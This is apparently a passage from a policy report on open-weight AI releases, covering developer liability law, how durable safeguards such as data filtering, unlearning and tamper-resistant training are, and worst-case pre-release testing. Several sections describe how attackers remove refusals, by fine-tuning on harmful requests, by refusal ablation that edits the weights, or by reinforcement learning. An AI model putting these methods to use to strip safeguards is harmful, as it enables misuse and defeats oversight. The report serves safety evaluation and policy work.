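Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, some courts presume that the user would have followed one. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, went further, reasoning that if conduct is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects such leniency to help some victims of AI when the developer's negligence is clear.

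This leniency helps most when nobody knows what would have happened. It would do little for a victim if investigators found two equally capable models on the attacker's computer. Yet if both developers had been careless, it would be troubling to let each escape liability by blaming the other. American courts faced a related problem with DES, a drug that many companies made. Victims often could not identify whose pills had harmed them, and some courts made the companies pay in proportion to their market shares. That works less well for AI models, because they differ far more than pills made to the same formula and their download figures are a poor guide to how often criminals use them.

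The difficulty of proof also creates a bad incentive. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can reduce its chance of liability by choosing the riskier form of release, which leaves victims with less evidence. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the chance that a court will find the choice itself unreasonable, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

Foreseeability should be easier to prove. Leading developers have publicly committed since 2023 to test their models for misuse, and could hardly claim that misuse never occurred to them. But the harm must still result from the risk that made the release careless. Suppose a release was negligent only because the model could help someone make a pathogen, and a fraudster used it to write convincing letters. The victim of the fraud could not rely on the developer's failure to test for biological risks. Grady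 gives the example of a barge that is damaged in a negligent collision, sent for repair, and struck by lightning at the wharf. The collision is the reason the barge was there, but the lightning strike was a coincidence. A shipowner who carelessly let explosive gas build up in the hold would still be responsible if lightning ignited it, because the risk of an explosion is what made the build-up dangerous.

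### Free weights and product liability

Developers sometimes release weights at no charge, and many programmers assume that free software carries no liability. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) argues that the law should treat harmful donated code like tainted donations of food and blood. At common law, a food donor's charitable motive does not affect liability. Legislatures have given donors some limited protections.

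Choi acknowledges that open-source software has long escaped liability in practice. Its contributors may be anonymous, unpaid and widely scattered, and software licences reinforce a tradition of not holding them responsible. These obstacles are much smaller for a large AI company that trains a model itself and publishes it under its own name. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi extends the argument to AI models and compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers to the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for harm they cause. Even if a free release brings great benefits, the ordinary reasons for requiring due care still apply.

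A victim might prefer to sue under product liability, because some of its rules do not require proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan identifies two obstacles. American law has not settled whether software counts as a product, and product liability covers only commercial sales and distribution. If a company gives away weights to increase demand for something else it sells, a court could reasonably treat the release as commercial. But a release with no commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, though negligence law still applies to it.

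Courts could extend product liability to every open release, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could make the wrong people liable. Because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who puts a free model into a free application could be liable for a defect that the original developer introduced. Besides, a model that follows a criminal's instructions may be working as its designers intended. The danger may lie in who can use it, and negligence is better suited to judging the decision to release it.

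### General-purpose tools and research

Developers have a serious objection to broad liability for misuse, because AI models have so many uses that almost any ability can also help a wrongdoer. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. If the developer had to pay just because its model made the theft possible, it would have good reason to make the model worse at teaching everyone.

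Supporters of strict liability can point to a 1978 Alaska decision, cited by Grady, in which a company that stored explosives was liable after criminals sabotaged its storage site. However, courts have generally not applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell or distribute dangerous things that others then misuse, and they have refused to do so for guns. The *Restatement (Third)* also excludes activities in common use, so the case for strict liability may weaken as capable models spread.

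The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues instead that liability should attach only to particular applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse. Negligence law lets courts distinguish between cases. If a developer gives weights to a reputable university, which carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool that misdiagnoses a patient, the university should normally answer for the mistake. That changes if the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

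Liability could also discourage useful research. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned NTIA that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. Lawsuits could have a similar effect, particularly on small research groups that cannot afford to defend themselves. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could dismiss weak claims early. This would reduce, but not eliminate, the cost of mistaken or speculative lawsuits. Choi's comparison with food suggests that legislatures could also protect noncommercial donors who meet basic standards but leave reckless donors liable.

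### The first AI lawsuits

The early American lawsuits over AI models offer little guidance on these questions. The cases Ramakrishnan lists, filed up to January 2026, are against companies such as Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI over chatbots they hosted. None tests whether a developer is liable for harm from open weights that someone else modified.

Lawsuits over chatbots give some indication of how courts may treat a developer's own conduct. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a claim over a chatbot and held that the chatbot was a product. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. In *Raine v OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a competitor's model. OpenAI replies that it tested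 the model thoroughly before and after release. Someone harmed by an open-weight model could make a similar allegation about rushed testing, but would also have to address a stranger's modifications to the model.

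## Which safeguards survive publication

A safeguard helps against deliberate misuse only if the person misusing the model cannot easily remove it. Researchers call this tamper resistance. They usually test it by fine-tuning the protected model on the kind of material the developer tried to keep out and recording how much training brings the unwanted ability back. They count that training in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, or in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes.

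A good result in such a test shows only that the testers' own attacks failed, and a better attack may exist. The most capable attacker also matters more than the average one, because other people can use the altered copies that attacker shares.

### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a huge amount of text. A developer can remove dangerous documents before this stage begins, so that the model never learns what they contain. Many developers already do some basic filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text but left filters tailored to individual harms for later.

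In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a training-data filter for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what the team had removed from their training text. The team used a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons information, the topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that specialists wrote about biology with both peaceful and hostile uses.

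The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained enough of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then read the flagged documents and rejected those it scored as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

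The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they could not compare the possible answers. The team had to prepare these questions carefully because picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal processing.

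Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's accuracy above chance by about a third. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

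The Anthropic study also shows that filters are hard to judge in advance. The classifier that best recognised dangerous text in a trial was too expensive to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained without a filter. A developer may discover such a failure only after a long training run, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may then have to start again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists high cost, errors and slow feedback as the main difficulties.

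Filtering is also difficult because a dangerous sentence may sit in an otherwise useful document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology and none that was noticeable in other subjects.

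Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with token filtering can still learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject. Some researchers had worried that a model with no knowledge of a subject could not learn this. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

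### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how far users could make up for a filter by supplying the missing information themselves. They asked the models 1,000 questions based on biology papers, with and without a summary of the relevant paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using it, and models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. But none of the safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

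O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. This limits the extra danger from the model when the information is easy to find and use, but less so when a novice could find a paper and would need a capable model to explain it.

Fine-tuning a filtered model is also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training material to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, a harmless stand-in, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be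 harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the material is easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences, much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and withheld viral proteins from the training data. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the protection was uneven.

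Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost skill. This cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, and most of the relevant sequences are in the public domain. The team measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

The two studies suggest that the strength of a filter depends largely on how scarce the removed material is. A filter adds little if anyone can download that material, but much more if an attacker would need experts to find or write a replacement. Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict that family well.

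Filtering training data appears to remove more knowledge from larger models, for both protein and text models. Researchers disagree about whether the filtering is also harder to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a bigger share of their original training to recover the lost knowledge, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. The answer matters because leading open models are far larger than those in the experiments. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI has released one with a trillion parameters. That is more than a hundred times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models had.

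The studies also differ on how much filtering improves on other methods. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing unlearning, a method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Undoing their best token filter took 13 times as much. The more than tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance* therefore may not hold for every filter, subject and model size.

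### Safeguards added to a finished model

A developer has to start filtering training data before the most expensive part of training. Other safeguards work on a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so a developer can add them in the last weeks before release. Refusal training changes only how the model responds and leaves the knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to erase or scramble the knowledge. Tamper-resistant training can protect either safeguard. Some versions simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that later fine-tuning has less effect.

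So far, unlearning has not been more durable than refusal training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which existing unlearning methods were about as easy to reverse as refusal training, because both mostly hid the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed. According to the paper, this happens because the methods mainly alter the largest patterns in the model's internal activity, which fine-tuning easily changes back. The paper's new method also alters smaller patterns, and these changes largely survived the attacks tested.

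The history of tamper-resistant training is a reason to wait for outside tests before relying on a reported safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR, applied it to both weapons knowledge and refusals, and reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined such claims later that year in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, tests by Qi's group and another group found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly for these reasons.

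Other methods have had similar trouble. Developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. A team that tests its own defence may choose attacks that the defence happens to handle well.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) put 21 open models through the same nine types of attack and searched for the most damaging version of each. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had added defences. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help, and excluded attacks that reduced a model's general ability by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Two larger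 models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But it cut the model's score on a general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models. None reliably withstood the attacks. Two made the Llama models nearly useless on the general test, yet attackers could still get harmful answers from those models.

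In the same study, these defences worked better under milder conditions. In a much shorter attack with only 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned defence reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, although it helped another model much less. This suggests that a defence could offer some protection when a company fine-tunes a model on data that accidentally includes a little harmful material. After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, one model's average score was 0.35 without a defence and 0.26 with a defence called CRL.

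A developer that relied on TAR in August 2024 could have cited the best published evidence at the time, but TAR has since failed so many tests that a developer relying on it in late 2026 would need a better reason. Refusal training is still worth doing because it takes few resources and most users never try to remove it, but a developer cannot rely on it to stop those who do.

*TamperBench* tested defences that keep a model refusing, but not data filtering, so it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model can have refusals that are easy to overcome and still be unable to give dangerous information about a subject it never learned.

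### Modules that a developer can leave out

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model, including vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. A developer could train a second, complete model for them, but that would be extremely expensive at the scale of leading models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method for getting several versions from a single training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

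A GRAM model has a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the core, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. For an open release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing the weights. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

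The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed about as much ability as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as usual. The single run used a fifth as much compute as training five separate filtered models.

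In one test, the team labelled only half of the training data by subject, and GRAM did better than filtering. Filtering let the unlabelled documents through, and the resulting model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 85% as much training. For GRAM, the figure was 60%. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on the same subject. This could be an advantage, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

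The developer must delete the module, not switch it off, because anyone who holds the weights could turn it back on. Roland and colleagues showed that doing so restores the ability in full. Deletion does not prevent someone from retraining the model. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability.

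GRAM is still an experimental method. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed tasks. Nobody yet knows how the separation holds up when a developer trains the model to follow instructions. A developer using GRAM must also decide before pretraining which subjects to separate.

### Guard models and locks

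A guard model is a separate model that reads requests to the main model and its answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. Meta's Llama Guard is an example. A developer can publish one alongside its weights, and a product builder can add a different one later. A guard can work with a main model of any size because it runs outside that model.

This independence is also the guard model's weakness. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that a developer cannot control the inputs or outputs of a model that people run directly. A guard model is therefore like the optional filter in the earlier illustration, which protected only careful users. It can stop a customer service tool from giving a teenager dangerous advice, but it will not stop a criminal who runs the model without it.

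A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only with a key, or only on approved chips. There is little public evidence on such locks for open models, and none of the experiments above tested one. If each user needs a key from the developer, the developer keeps some control after release, but the model is then closer to a hosted model running on the user's own machine than to an open release. Users may be unable to run it offline, study it freely or keep using it after the developer withdraws support.

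A lock also has to hold on every machine that runs the model. If one person extracts the unprotected weights, that copy can spread with all of the model's abilities intact. A developer that considers the unlocked model too dangerous to publish is therefore relying on nobody ever breaking the lock.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best against knowledge that is specialised, precise and confined to relatively few documents. Much of biological weapons knowledge fits this description, which makes it the strongest case for filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But filtering out a whole field also deprives legitimate users of useful knowledge. Removing only a niche topic would deprive them of less, though Casper and colleagues report that this has not produced durable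 safeguards so far.

Filters also vary in quality. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filter used for OpenAI's gpt-oss models ineffective, and note that developers often do not say how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that leading developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details of how they checked the result. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore weak evidence that its model is safe.

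Filtering is much less suited to removing hacking ability. The same knowledge helps people attack computers and defend them, and a model that writes good software has already learned much of what a hacker needs. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. GRAM's cybersecurity result does not settle this, because the team withheld security research papers, not general programming knowledge, and did not test whether the model could break into anything. For now, a developer worried about its model's hacking ability cannot rely on a filter to remove it without also making the model worse at programming and defence.

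Removing abusive and sexual images from the training data is worthwhile, and *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that safety filtering had a negligible effect on the quality of an image generator's pictures. But a generator trained only on images that four automated judges all rated safe still had an unsafe rate of 13.6%. Further training on entirely safe pictures, chosen for their beauty, raised the rate for every model in the study. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, and someone who wants to add sexual content can find examples without rare expertise. Filtering can make such images less common in ordinary use, but it protects much less against people who set out to make them.

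Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models whose developers scored training text on five levels of safety and filtered it for harmful content in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model does not need precise facts to be rude or agree to a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent such behaviour. Refusal training and guard models address it more directly, at least for users who leave them in place.

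The table compares the safeguards, assuming a developer applies each one to a harm it suits. "Low" resistance means a moderately skilled person can usually remove the safeguard at little cost.

| Safeguard | Latest point at which it can be added | Resistance to deliberate removal | Benefit against accidental misuse | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Moderate if the missing material is scarce, low if it is public | High for specialised knowledge, lower for imagery and behaviour | Loss of the removed subject and some harmless material |
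| Withheld modules | Design before pretraining, deletion just before release | Similar to filtering in small tests | Probably similar to filtering | Loss of the subject, unless the developer offers the full model to approved users |
| Refusal training | Just before release | Low | Good at first, but harmless fine-tuning can weaken it | Some refusals of harmless requests |
| Unlearning | Just before release | Low | Some, but harmless fine-tuning can reverse it | Possible damage to related abilities |
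| Tamper-resistant training | Just before release | Low against strong attacks | Some against light or accidental retraining | From a slight to a severe loss of general ability |
| Guard model | Any time, including after release | None | High where product builders keep it on | Extra computing and some false alarms |
| Encryption or hardware lock | At release | Uncertain, and none once someone extracts the weights | Little, since it does not change the model's answers | Loss of offline use, free study or choice of hardware |

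## Testing the weights and staging their release

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove most of the safeguards added at the end of training, so testing the model as shipped reveals little about the version an attacker would use. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs to know what the model could do once someone removes its refusals, trains it further and connects it to other tools. The developer must also decide whether to publish the weights immediately or widen access in stages, with a chance to stop at each one.

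### The shipped model and the stripped one

A team at the research organisation FAR.AI measured this difference in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team removed refusals either by fine-tuning a model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers or by refusal ablation, which needs no training. For ablation, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern that accompanies refusal, then edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce it.

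The team then multiplied the share of test questions about dangerous subjects that a model answered correctly by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. For example, a model that answers 85% of the questions correctly scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions stripped of their refusals complied with up to 95%. The models' knowledge barely changed, because the refusals had only hidden it. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so refusals hid more danger in the larger models. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would have seen roughly the same low compliance rate at almost every size.

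The score is a rough measure because the knowledge questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on a real request for help with a weapon. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, although refusal ablation hardly affected them.

Attackers can also teach a model new skills through further training. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives some idea of how much this can add. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, and all of its gains came from later training. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Few attackers have Z.AI's resources, but a state agency might. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have given little warning of how much its base model could still improve.

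### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful new help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

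In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked a near-final version of the model themselves. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's system for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

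The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a harder, professional set for the final test.

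They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model outscored human experts. It still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

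Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

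OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not increase it substantially.

This was a much better test than counting how often the shipped model refused. A well-funded attacker might still do better, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody trained the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier.

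The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss fell below a level of ability that OpenAI considered tolerable. It is weaker evidence that the release added little risk, because the public could not use o3 without its safeguards. The comparison with other open models is more relevant to the added risk, but the team did not fine-tune those models in the same way. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

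### Which attacker to imagine

How worrying a worst-case test result is depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed, since each failure could raise an alarm. It would matter much less to a well-funded group searching a copy of some software for flaws on its own computers.

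In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker before they test. The profile has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. Zhang compares this with medical trials, in which researchers commit to a plan of analysis in advance. A developer that commits to a profile in advance cannot dismiss an unfavourable result afterwards by deciding that no realistic attacker would have that much money or time.

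For an open release, the threat profile should include capable attackers even if they are rare, because they can share an altered model with everyone else. It should also include people who combine their expertise with a model stripped of its safeguards. A microbiologist and a novice using the same model pose different dangers, and a test designed for one may miss the danger posed by the other.

Tests on this scale are too expensive for every release. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with less demanding tests and moving to harder ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Evaluators might, for example, give the model more realistic tasks, more time or access to tools. They should stop when they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A university releasing a small translation model might finish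 after an afternoon of standard tests, while a company releasing a model that finds software flaws might need to fine-tune it for hacking and hire outside specialists.

Few developers seem to match their tests to the risks of open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders can't rely on those.

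### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

OpenAI put more emphasis than in its earlier releases on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond existing alternatives, because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had applied this idea to open models in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a later broad agreement to judge openness by its marginal risk.

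The result depends on which alternatives the developer compares the model with. An open model weaker than every leading hosted model may still increase the danger, because companies that host models can block requests and close accounts. Even if an equally capable open model is already available, a new one may add some risk by being cheaper, smaller or easier to fine-tune. According to Casper and colleagues, the added risk of open models over closed ones is still unclear.

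A rule based only on marginal risk can also permit a large increase in danger through a series of small ones. Suppose developers consider a 3-point rise on a 100-point test of dangerous ability negligible, and each new open model scores 3 points higher than the one before. After ten releases, the best open model's score has risen by 30 points, although every developer could truthfully report that its own model added little.

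Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review how far abilities have risen over several releases. For example, developers could compare each model with both its latest rival and a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

An absolute limit is more effective if developers agree to it, or a regulator imposes it, early in a series of releases. By the tenth release, the nine earlier models are already public, so a developer that withholds the tenth loses the whole benefit of releasing it but removes only the last 3 points, a small part of the danger.

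### How far open models trail closed ones

After a closed model is released, defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an open model with similar abilities, whose use nobody can monitor. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimate came from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, which included Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its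 methods to get the most out of them.

More recently, *Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months. It came out after the release of GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked as the best open model for hacking. The two organisations used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the gap has widened since July. The gap also varies by ability. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across its general index.

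A gap of a few months may still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and UK AISI later tested Kimi K3 and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

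Closed models can improve a great deal in those months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model released four months later can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one released seven months later about 2.8 times as long. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded this trend.

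By the time an open-weight model is ready for release, hosted models with similar abilities have usually been in use for months, and the companies running them may have seen how criminals try to use them. The open-weight developer can also learn from that experience if those companies share it, but it still has to test whether its own model becomes more dangerous without safeguards.

### Lower thresholds and three zones

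Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It covers open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, and it sets a lower threshold for concern than for hosted models. An ability may be tolerable on a server where the developer can check users and block requests, yet too dangerous in a file that anyone can change.

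Tse and colleagues set the threshold by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. An ability that is too dangerous this year might therefore become acceptable once hospitals secure their networks or laboratories that make DNA to order start screening orders. Open models can strengthen such defences, but under the framework, this counts as a benefit only if the defences improve faster than the threats.

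The framework gives no formula for combining the four, so two careful developers could disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold. It does use three zones to connect the result to a release decision.

| Zone | Risk after considering hostile modifications | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips or fine-tunes the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of their effects |
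| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example through an API or by approving each user |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release until a new assessment |

The framework differs most from its general companion in the yellow zone, because a developer cannot rely on identity checks and filters after publishing the weights. The developer may therefore have to keep a yellow-zone model on its own servers or limit downloads to approved users. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others limit the harm.

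The amount of testing also depends on how the model compares with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that surpass it, standardised tests for models that match it, and simpler checks for those well behind. They also ask developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. This is sensible because GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking even though its base model was unchanged, and a developer that assumed the danger was the same would have missed this.

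Ranking a model against the closed frontier can understate its danger as the frontier itself becomes more dangerous. A model well behind the best closed systems of late 2026 may be far ahead of anything that caused concern in 2025. Developers should therefore use the comparison to help decide how much to test, but judge the model's own abilities before choosing a zone.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

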